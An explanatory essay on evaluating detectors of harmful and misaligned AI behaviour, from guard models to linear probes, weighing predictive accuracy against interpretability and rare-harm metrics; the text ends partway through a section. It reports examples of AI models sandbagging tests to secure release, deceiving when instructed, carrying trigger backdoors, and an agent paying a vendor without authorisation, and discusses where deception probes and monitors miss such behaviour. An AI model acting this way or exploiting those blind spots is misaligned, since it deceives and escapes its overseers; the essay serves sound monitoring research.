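# Judging detectors of harmful and misaligned AI behaviour: predictive accuracy and interpretability as criteria

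## What the detectors are and the two questions one can ask of them

Companies that offer large language models to the public, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use both training and detectors to keep those systems from doing harm. A detector is any method that scores a text, a conversation or the internal state of a model for harm or misalignment. Misalignment roughly means that an AI system is acting against its developers' intentions. Some detectors are themselves large language models, while others consist of a few thousand numbers or a one-line rule. Developers use them to block requests, select conversations for human review and examine new models before release. There is less agreement on how to judge a detector. One can judge it only by how often it is right on new cases, or also require that people understand the quantities inside it.

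### What the detectors look for

A harm classifier looks for content or requests that a written policy forbids. Google DeepMind built one to catch people who ask Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how it works. A request for the steps of an SQL injection attack (a way to break into a database by typing text into a web form) should trigger the classifier. A request to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 should not, even though the two requests share much of their vocabulary. Security experts selected and labelled short requests of both kinds, and the classifier has to predict such labels for unlabelled requests.

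A misalignment classifier is meant to detect when an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Much of the research concerns strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, so an honest mistake does not count. One of the paper's examples is a model that does badly in a test on purpose because it reasons that a poor result makes its release more likely. Its answers could be identical to those of a model that lacks the ability, and only the reason for giving them would differ. This is largely why researchers look inside the model for signs of deception, and why they have so few examples they can label with confidence.

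Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. A harm classifier would not flag any single message in the exchange, and whether the payment is misalignment or a mistake depends on what the model had understood.

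Both kinds of detector are in use. Google has put misuse probes based on the DeepMind work into Gemini. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a misalignment monitor for five months on tens of millions of transcripts from its own coding agents. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of these were OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer behaviour such as coherent scheming.

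### What they read and what training fits

The most direct method is to have a second language model, called a guard model, read the text. Developers can build one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.19 million samples to classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The developers included pairs such as a question about how to make a bomb and a question about how to make a cake, so that the models would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

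A guard model trained in this way learns the policy indirectly, from examples that people labelled under it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a different design, in which the developer gives the model the written policy together with the content, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model. Kramár and colleagues also tried ordinary Gemini models with a fixed prompt. This method fits no parameters to the task, so the developer can adjust only the wording of the prompt.

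A linear probe does not read the text. It reads activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes the text, and it turns them into a score by a short formula:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **x** is a list of activations from one layer of the model, taken either at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) or as an average over all tokens. The list **w** has the same length and holds one weight for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The number *b* shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. With three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = −0.2, the products add up to 0.5, the shifted total is 0.3 and the score is about 0.57. Training finds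 the **w** and *b* that bring the scores of labelled examples as close as possible to their labels, without changing the language model. A real probe is longer but still fairly small. Jiao and Anderson's probe on the small open model Qwen3-4B has 2,560 weights.

Researchers who use probes expect so simple a formula to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) summarises as the idea that concepts such as harmfulness lie along straight directions in the space of activations. If that is so, **w** only has to point in the right direction. Jiao and Anderson found some support for the hypothesis in pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and final actions, which differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. The verdict scores of three guard models ranked the unsafe transcript above the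 safe one no more often than chance. A direction estimated from the activations inside those same guard models ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Probes also add little computation, since the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway.

How one condenses a long text into a single **x** matters a good deal, because averaging dilutes the signal from one harmful line among a million harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks they placed in very long prompts. The designs they preferred first pass the activations through a small neural network and then pick out the highest-scoring stretch of text.

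A probe can also run on a translation of the activations. Single activations tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, which makes them hard to name. A sparse autoencoder, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, is a network that rewrites **x** as a much longer list **h** in which nearly all entries are zero:

$$\mathbf{h} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c})$$

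The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training fits the matrix **W** and the offsets **c**. A second set of weights rebuilds **x** from **h**, and training penalises both the error in the rebuilt **x** and the total size of the entries in **h**. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will stand for one thing that a person can name. The detector is again a weighted sum, with **h** in place of **x**. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits such a probe to 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, with a penalty that drives weights to zero and so leaves fewer features to inspect.

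At the far end are detectors short enough to read aloud. A point score might give two points for a request that names a weapon and one for a request that asks for quantities, and flag anything that reaches three. *GAVEL* (2026) uses logical rules over named elements of a model's behaviour, for instance:

$$c_8 \wedge (c_2 \vee c_6 \vee c_{20})$$

This rule fires when the model is creating content for the user (element 8) and at least one of three dangerous kinds of solicitation is present. Anyone can understand the rule, but another detector identifies the elements from the model's activations, and one cannot check that step by reading the rule.

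### From a score to a flag

A detector flags a case when the case's score is above a threshold that someone has set. As an invented example, suppose that a detector scores 1,000 conversations, 50 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (40 of 59, or about 68%). The first two rates each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it falls when harm becomes rarer even if the detector has not changed.

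Raising the threshold removes both harmful and harmless conversations from the left-hand column, leaving perhaps 30 harmful and 4 harmless ones. Precision is then 88%, but the detector misses 20 harmful conversations instead of 10. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

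Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on everyday traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. Because attacks are rare and everyday users are numerous, they were willing to miss some attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms on everyday traffic.

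A detector can also have two thresholds. In a cascade, a probe that needs little compute classifies the cases with very low or very high scores and passes the rest to a guard model. Kramár and colleagues' cascade sent about 8% of cases to a prompted Gemini model and had a lower error than either part alone, though with wide error bars. The developer also decides what happens after a flag, and can block the answer, send the conversation to a human reviewer or just keep a record.

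### The two questions

The first question is how well a detector's outputs match the reference labels, the answers used to score it, on cases not used in its training. The table above shows this. The second question is whether the detector's fitted parameters mean what we say they mean. A developer who calls **w** a "deception direction" is making a claim about what the weights respond to, and that claim could be false even where the detector's flags are correct.

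The linear probe shows how different the two can be, because nothing about it is hidden. One can print every number in **w**. As Jiao and Anderson do, one can split the difference between two agent transcripts' scores exactly into 2,560 terms, but none of those terms has a name. More than one **w** can also work. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate deceptive from honest answers, removed each one they found and searched again. They found about 20 in one model and nearly 100 in others.

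An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how training labels can leave it unclear what a probe tracks. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model's task is to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. Suppose one trains a probe to recover the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations the true bit is also the answer the task requires, so the labels fit a probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks the required answer equally well. The two probes would give opposite scores in conversations with rivals.

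Jayabahu compared two such probes on the model Llama-3.1-8B, which he had instructed to deceive rivals. He had fitted one probe under the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) being tested, and the other under a different system prompt. Both classified new ally conversations without error. On the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other had an AUROC of 0.080, meaning that the latter ranked nearly everything backwards. A developer who tested only on ally conversations would have called both truth probes. The game is artificial, with one-character answers and the secret stated in the prompt, so the result shows that this confusion can occur but not how often.

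The two questions are related, since a test of prediction exposed the difference here. But the test had to use cases where the rival descriptions disagree, and one can choose such cases only if one already suspects that the parameters might mean something else.

The same doubt applies to probes for real misalignment. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for a deception probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, and argues that such probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. If that is right, the name "misalignment probe" overstates what these probes detect, because a model that pursued a harmful aim without such a conflict could pass unflagged.

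A detector can also be easy to interpret but inaccurate. For example, a rule that flags every message containing the word "bomb" will flag questions about bath bombs and miss a request for an explosive that uses its chemical name.

Which question one asks first can affect, among other things, the choice of detector. Kramár and colleagues ranked their candidates by a single weighted test error and by cost. Their selected probe did nearly as well as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it is harder to interpret than a plain linear probe because it has a neural network in front of it, so someone who needed to explain its weights might have chosen a different detector.

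It also affects what a flag may be used for. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers in domains such as biology to decide which content its slower reasoning model should review. For that purpose, a classifier only has to miss little harmful material, and if it responds to something odd, it wastes some computing. But suspending a user's account because of a score, or announcing that a model has lied, requires reason to think that the score measures what it is named for.

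The stakes are highest when a detector raises no alert and a developer takes that as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI's monitor went five months without a top-severity alert, which is reassuring only to the extent that it would have flagged a scheming model. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught every interaction that employees had separately flagged, which is evidence of predictive accuracy for the kind of misconduct that employees notice. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed for a comparable test on strategic deception. Until researchers have them, the case for trusting a detector when it raises no alert has to rest partly on knowing what it responds to.

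## Prediction and explanation in statistical modelling

Long before language models existed, statisticians argued about whether to judge a fitted model by its predictions or by what its parameters reveal about the process behind the data. Most later writers respond to a paper by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had earlier spent thirteen years as a consultant, often working on problems that resemble detection. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to predict high ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, using more than 450 weather variables. The project failed because the method raised too many false alarms. He had more success with a decision tree that used a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments its molecules break into, to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for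 those without. In both projects, Breiman judged the method by its errors on data he had set aside.

### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box. Inputs *x* go in, such as a patient's test results, and a response *y* comes out, such as whether the patient survives. A statistician may want to predict *y* for future patients or to learn how nature connects *y* to *x*. In what Breiman calls the data modelling culture, the statistician begins by assuming what is in the box, for example:

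$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Mx_M + \varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise. The statistician estimates the coefficients *b* from the data and interprets them as facts about nature, so a positive *b*₁ means that *y* rises with *x*₁ when the other inputs stay the same. The statistician usually checks the model with a yes-or-no test of whether the data are compatible with the assumed equation. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the inside of the box as unknown. Its members look for any function of *x*, such as a neural network, and judge it only by how close its output comes to *y* on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and he thought this had led them to many doubtful conclusions.

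His argument starts from the point that coefficients describe the assumed model, and describe nature only if the model resembles it. He mentions a study of whether a university discriminated against women in its salaries, in which researchers fitted a linear equation with gender and measures of academic performance as inputs. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and readers accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had checked whether an equation of that form could have produced the salaries.

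Breiman argues that the standard tests are too weak to expose a bad model when there are many variables. He simulated data with seven input variables and a known amount of curvature, and the tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Statisticians also check a model by looking for patterns in its errors. William Cleveland, who helped develop that method, admitted at a seminar in 1993 that it could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions.

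As a result, many models pass, and they can imply different things about nature. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. Suppose one wants the best equation that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many will usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. In Breiman's illustration, one such equation uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and a third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Someone who wanted to know which variables matter would get three different answers and have no good reason to prefer one. More flexible methods have the same problem. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

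Breiman thought the natural way to test how well a model resembles nature was to give both the same new inputs and compare the outputs. He therefore advised finding the most accurate model first and trying to understand it afterwards. He believed that the most accurate methods are complicated, and accepted that this makes them harder to understand. He invented the random forest, a large set of decision trees grown with some randomness, which vote on each case. On a standard test of letter recognition, a forest misclassified 3.4% of cases and a single tree 12.4%. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

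The last step in the argument is the least obvious. Breiman claims that an accurate black box also provides better information about nature than a simple model that predicts badly. His evidence comes from records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. He compared a random forest with logistic regression, which uses the same formula as the linear probe, a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid. These are the error rates he reports:

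| Method | Error on patients left out of the fitting |
|---|---|
| Predicting that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 only | 14.3% |

In the full logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their uncertainty, so a data modeller would have called them the most important. But a regression on these two alone did worse than assuming that every patient survives. To find out what the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, and either of them alone gave the forest most of its accuracy.

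The example is a warning to anyone who infers importance from the weights of a linear probe. But it is small, since the gap between the forest and the full regression is about eight patients in 155. It also leaves open which of the two variables matters to the disease, because they are highly correlated and the forest can use either in place of the other.

### The replies

The journal printed several comments with the paper. Brad Efron, a statistician at Stanford, asked in what sense any of these variables was "important". In his earlier analysis of many random resamples of the hepatitis data, variable 12 or 17 had seemed important in 60% of the resamples, and variable 19 in 59%. Breiman conceded that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. Bruce Hoadley, who developed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, argued that whenever an accurate black box relies on some variable,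 one can find another that is equally accurate without it. If so, the Rashomon effect is a problem for Breiman's own method too, because shuffling the inputs shows which variables one forest uses, and another forest that predicts just as well may use different ones.

Efron also thought that prediction was "only occasionally sufficient" as a goal. A post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly. Peter Gregory, a doctor at Stanford who studied the hepatitis patients, wanted to understand the medical basis of the disease as well as make predictions. Efron warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones in comparisons of accuracy, partly because researchers choose favourable examples and put more effort into tuning the new method, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise. Both problems can arise when the developer of a new detector compares it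 with existing ones.

The British statistician David Cox disagreed with Breiman most sharply. Cox accepted, somewhat against his inclinations, that a purely empirical black box can be best when the cases to be predicted are much like the data, as in short-term flood forecasts. But he wrote that many predictions are made "under quite different conditions from the data". His examples were how the British epidemic of variant CJD (a fatal brain disease) would develop, and how US cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Such predictions can't be tested on held-out data, because none of it comes from the changed conditions. Cox thought they become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

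Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and agreed with it. He wrote that in such cases it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. I think this is a large concession, because it means that accuracy on held-out cases is decisive only where future cases resemble them. Hoadley had made a similar point from business experience. A test sample is usually a random draw from the current population, and the population changes, so Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. Breiman agreed again, and recommended collecting data in the new setting.

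Twenty years later, Robert Kass, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the same objection in *The Two Cultures* (Kass, 2021). Testing on held-out data assumes that the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases of interest. Kass considers this appropriate in many technological and business settings but very strange in most of science, where scientists trust results that hold up across different, closely related situations.

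Kass also thinks that Breiman held statistical models to a standard they cannot meet. Breiman treated a model as a claim about the mechanism that produced the data, whereas statisticians mostly use models as approximations and, at their best, try hard to find where they fail. Kass's example is a kind of text classifier from 1964. The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace wanted to know whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 disputed essays in *The Federalist*. From 70 essays of known authorship, they estimated how often each man used 165 selected words. The evidence favoured Madison for all 12 essays, decisively for ten and strongly for the other two. They then checked whether a few words had too much influence and whether simpler methods gave the same result, and they considered fraud. Since each parameter described one author's use of one word, they knew what to check.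 Their study is good evidence that one can both test a model's predictions and interpret its parameters.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that Breiman's division leaves out the most important kind of model, the causal model. Both of Breiman's cultures, he says, only describe data, one in an interpretable style and the other in an uninterpretable one. A descriptive model estimates p(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among cases where we observe *x*. A causal model estimates p(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if we set *x* ourselves. These probabilities can differ widely. For example, people who carry umbrellas are more likely to get rained on, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

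Pearl arranges questions on a ladder, with association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). Answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. In an exchange printed with the essay, the statistician Ying Nian Wu objected that all models make predictions, and that a causal model just predicts for a different distribution, the one that results from intervening. Pearl replied that this is true but unhelpful, because it does not tell us which model we can use to answer which question, or what information we need to do so. Once a causal model has been used to determine what to estimate, he is happy to use an uninterpretable algorithm to estimate it. On Pearl's view, then, interpretable weights are not necessarily causal, and an explanation can use uninterpretable parts.

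In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenges Breiman's belief that accuracy requires complexity. She argues that small models predict about as well as black boxes for most tabular data with noisy outcomes. In her view, the Rashomon effect helps explain this, since some of the many good models are likely to be simple. Rudin thinks Breiman missed this because his simple models were too crude. He compared forests with straight-line equations, and with trees grown by a method that makes one split at a time and never searches for the best tree overall. Modern computers can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

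Rudin makes an exception for problems in which the input almost determines the label, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She includes computer vision and language processing here, and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in these fields. Many detectors read text, so her result may not hold for them. She agrees with Pearl that interpretability and causation are separate matters. For example, a model may use past crimes to predict whether someone will offend again in a way that anyone can follow, even though the past crimes do not cause the future ones.

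### Why a false model can predict better

The disputants so far mostly agree that prediction and explanation are different goals. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli shows that the true model need not be the best predictor. She defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using a model or algorithm to predict new observations. The explanatory modeller has a theory about concepts such as trust or poverty and needs measurable variables to stand for them. The fitted equation has to match the theory, since its coefficients are supposed to test that theory. The predictive modeller needs only the measured variables and will accept any equation that predicts well.

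A variable can therefore suit one purpose but not the other. Shmueli describes a study in which researchers tried to explain the final prices of 461 coin auctions on eBay. The number of bidders probably affects the price, but they left it out because it depends on the bidders' own choices and would have distorted the other coefficients. Someone forecasting the final price halfway through an auction would want to use the number of bidders so far.

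To show how a false model can win, Shmueli uses a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction. Let *f*(*x*) be the true average response for an input *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the prediction of a model fitted to a sample of data. A different sample would have led to a different *g*. Averaged over all possible samples, and over the noise in the new case *Y*, the error is:

$$E\big[(Y-g(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{irreducible variance}} + \underbrace{\big(E[g(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(g(x))}_{\text{estimation variance}}$$

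To derive this, one splits the error *Y* − *g*(*x*) into the noise in the new case, the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction, and the gap between that average and the prediction from this sample. Squaring the sum gives the three terms above plus cross-products, which average to zero because the noise in the new case is independent of the sample.

Even a perfect model cannot remove the irreducible variance. Bias comes from using an equation of the wrong form. Estimation variance comes from having a limited sample, and it tends to grow with the number of parameters. An explanatory modeller mainly wants to keep bias low, because a biased equation misrepresents the theory. A predictive modeller cares only about keeping the sum of the three low.

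Suppose that a response depends strongly on one variable and weakly on another. The true model includes both, and the simplified model leaves out the weak one.

| | Irreducible variance | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Simplified model | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.22 |

The simplified model is wrong on average by about 0.32, the square root of 0.10. But its predictions vary less from sample to sample, which lowers its expected error by more than the bias raises it. With ten times as much data, both estimation variances would fall to roughly a tenth. The true model would then predict better, with an expected error of about 1.03, compared with about 1.11 for the simplified model.

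Shmueli also gives the exact condition for linear regression. If the simplified model omits a single variable, it has the lower expected error, averaged over the inputs in the sample, when

$$\sigma^2 > \beta^2 S$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β is the omitted variable's true coefficient. To get *S*, one removes from the omitted variable whatever the other variables already predict, squares what is left for each case and adds up the squares. From this she draws four conditions that favour the false model: very noisy data, a small coefficient on the omitted variable, high correlation between the variables, and a small sample or a narrow range of the omitted variable.

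Another invented example shows the effect of each one. It starts with 100 cases, σ² = 1, β = 0.2, and an omitted variable that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other variable. Each later row changes one thing.

| Situation | σ² | β²*S* | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | True model |
| Noisier data | 5 | 4 | Simplified model |
| Smaller coefficient (0.05) | 1 | 0.25 | Simplified model |
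| Correlation of 0.9 between the variables | 1 | 0.76 | Simplified model |
| Only 20 cases | 1 | 0.8 | Simplified model |

Breiman's hepatitis results probably reflect a similar trade-off. Logistic regression had a lower error with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables, in a small sample where at least two variables were highly correlated. The match is only approximate, because the formula is for squared error and Breiman measured the share of cases classified wrongly.

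The result also shows why one cannot infer that a model is true from its accuracy. Even if the simplified model predicts better, by 1.22 to 1.30, the omitted variable may still have an effect. Shmueli found that the opposite mistake is also common. Researchers in several fields inferred that a model would predict well because it closely fitted the data they already had. She treats explanatory power (the strength of the causal relationship that a model indicates) and predictive power (its accuracy on new data) as separate dimensions, and wants researchers to report both. Sailors long navigated by Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, even though it wrongly explains the planets' motion by having them circle the Earth.

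Economists similarly distinguish problems that need a good prediction from problems that need a good parameter estimate. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning solves the first kind, while economists usually face the second. A face recognition algorithm learns to predict from pixels whether a photograph contains a face, and nobody needs to know the true coefficient of a pixel. To take an invented example, a city deciding which restaurants to inspect needs to predict well which kitchens are dirty, but if it wants to know whether inspections reduce food poisoning, it needs a good estimate of one parameter, the effect of an inspection.

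An algorithm built for prediction may estimate such parameters badly. If two inputs are nearly always equal, for example, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same predictions, so scoring the algorithm on its predictions does little to identify the true weights. Mullainathan and Spiess warn that convenient software makes it easy to run these algorithms and misread their output. They recommend looking for tasks that really are prediction tasks.

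### What carries over to detectors

Flagging is a prediction task. When a harm classifier blocks a request for attack code, the developer relies on the flag to match the label a security expert would have given. Breiman's criterion of accuracy on new cases is the right one for that purpose, whether or not the weights describe anything real. Shmueli's result also implies that a developer should not reject a detector just because it is too simple to be true. Probes often have many correlated inputs and few labelled examples, which are two of the conditions for her result. The sparse autoencoder probe described earlier was trained on 1,800 prompts with a penalty that drove weights to zero. Such a penalty adds some bias but reduces estimation variance. This may well improve the flags, but it makes a weight of zero poor evidence that the feature has nothing to do with harm.

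The Rashomon effect applies almost unchanged to deception detectors. Boxo and colleagues found many directions that separate deceptive from honest answers, which closely parallel Breiman's three equations. Accuracy alone cannot justify calling any one of these directions *the* deception direction.

Breiman's criterion is harder to apply when the detector has to work under new conditions. Jayabahu's probes read a model that he had instructed to deceive. A developer who wants to catch a model deceiving strategically and without instruction is making the kind of prediction that worried Cox. Breiman's remedy was to collect data in the new setting, but researchers lack examples of this kind of deception. So although a misalignment classifier's output is a prediction, held-out accuracy is weaker evidence that it works than it is for a harm classifier whose developer can keep labelling new traffic.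 Some understanding of what the detector responds to therefore helps with the prediction itself. Kass's advice to try to break the model is also useful, and Jayabahu's conversations with rivals were such a test.

People who study language models have an advantage that Breiman lacked when he studied nature. They can record every activation inside the model, change some of them and run the same conversation again, which a doctor cannot do with a hepatitis patient. This lets them learn about the effects of interventions, the second rung of Pearl's ladder, fairly easily. But they have to carry out the intervention, and fitting a probe is not one, because the probe's weights only reflect which activations go together with a label. An accurate probe could detect a model's representation that its answer is false even if that representation had no influence on the answer.

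A claim about why a model misbehaves is therefore an explanatory claim, even if an accurate detector prompted it. In the earlier example, a model fails a test on purpose to make its release more likely. A flag on its transcript predicts that a well-informed reviewer would call the behaviour deceptive. The claim that the model failed *because* it wanted to be released means that it would have done better if it had expected a poor result to delay its release. A developer could test this by telling the model that poor results delay release and giving it the test again. If its score stayed the same, the explanation would be in doubt, but the flag might still be correct, since the model could be failing on purpose for some other reason.

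## Measuring predictive performance when harm is rare

Flagging is a prediction task, so a detector can be judged by counting its errors on new cases. Different ways of counting errors can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. The rankings differ most when harm is rare, as it is in the traffic of a chatbot with millions of ordinary users.

### What "accuracy" can mean

Baker, Bosch and colleagues distinguish two senses of "accuracy" in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. In machine learning, it means the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. Officials and the general public use it more loosely to mean how well a model predicts what it is supposed to predict, which could be measured by recall, precision or several other metrics.

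A probe from 2024 shows how far these measures can diverge. Researchers at Anthropic had built backdoors into language models so that they misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A probe on the models' activations detected the misbehaviour with an AUROC of about 0.99. At false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, its true positive rates were 25.6%, 89.5% and 96.8%. The table applies these published rates to a million conversations, using an invented base rate of one bad conversation in 10,000.

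| Setting | Bad cases flagged (of 100) | Harmless cases flagged | Recall | Precision | Share of all cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 99.99% |
| False positive rate 0.1% | 26 | 1,000 | 25.6% | 2.5% | 99.89% |
| False positive rate 1% | 89 | 9,999 | 89.5% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| False positive rate 5% | 97 | 49,995 | 96.8% | 0.2% | 95.0% |

Someone who judged the probe only by its accuracy would switch it off. They would choose the loosest threshold if they looked only at recall, and the strictest if they looked only at precision.

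Precision is so low because of the base rate. If π is the share of bad cases in the traffic, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

At the strictest setting, correct alarms make up 0.0001 × 0.256, or about 0.0000256, of all cases. False alarms make up 0.9999 × 0.001, which is nearly 40 times as much. On a test set in which half the cases are bad, the same probe at the same threshold would have a precision of 99.6%. Researchers often build test sets with roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases, so precision measured on them is a very poor guide to precision in use.

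A precision of 2.5% can still be useful for human review, because a reviewer would have to read about 40 flagged conversations to find a bad one, compared with 10,000 conversations picked at random. That precision is far too low for suspending accounts automatically. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 39,000. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would need some 117,000 harmless test cases without a single false alarm, because when a detector flags none of *n* harmless cases, the usual 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*.

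### The ROC curve and the area under it

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing produces the diagonal between those corners.

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) describes the area under the ROC curve as an average of true positive rates in which every false positive rate has the same weight. For rare harm, these weights are very strange. No company would let a detector flag more than half of its harmless traffic, yet thresholds that do so get half of the weight. False positive rates below 0.1% get a thousandth of it. The Anthropic probe could therefore miss three quarters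 of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 0.1% and still have an area close to 1.

Two detectors with the same area under the ROC curve can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. Hypothetical detector A scores 60% of the bad cases above every harmless case and ranks the rest at random among the harmless cases, so its area is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Hypothetical detector B scores every bad case above 80% of the harmless cases but below the other 20%, so its area is also 0.8. A developer using A can catch 60% of the bad cases without any false alarms, but one using B must flag 20% of the harmless cases before catching any bad ones.

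If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, that detector is better however one weighs false positives against false negatives. When the curves cross, as those of A and B do, Dyrland and colleagues show that the detector with the larger area under its curve may be the worse choice. The better choice depends on the height of each curve near the threshold the developer will use.

Baker and colleagues defend the AUROC against critics who wanted to drop it from fields such as the prediction of school dropout and reoffending. They argue that it is more robust to class imbalance than accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any data set, which makes results easier to compare. They also doubt that performance at a single threshold is all that matters. Many models only advise a human, who may respond differently to different scores, and new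 data will differ somewhat from the test data. They therefore consider a model that does well across a range of thresholds a safer choice than one known to do well at a single threshold.

The point about neighbouring thresholds also holds for detectors, and it supports using what Baker and colleagues call the partial area, which covers only the false positive rates that someone might use. But when harm is rare, the AUROC's robustness to imbalance makes it misleading. The probe's AUROC would be the same whether one conversation in two were bad or one in a million, but at the same threshold a far larger share of its flags would be false alarms in the second case. A developer can avoid this problem by reporting the true positive rate at a few low, fixed false positive rates, and by drawing the curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as 10% to 100%.

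### Putting a price on each error

Dyrland and colleagues think the measure should follow from how much harm each kind of error does. They illustrate this with an invented factory whose components are either durable or short-lived. A classifier decides which components go into which devices. Putting a short-lived component in a device that needs a durable one does great damage, much more than the opposite mistake.

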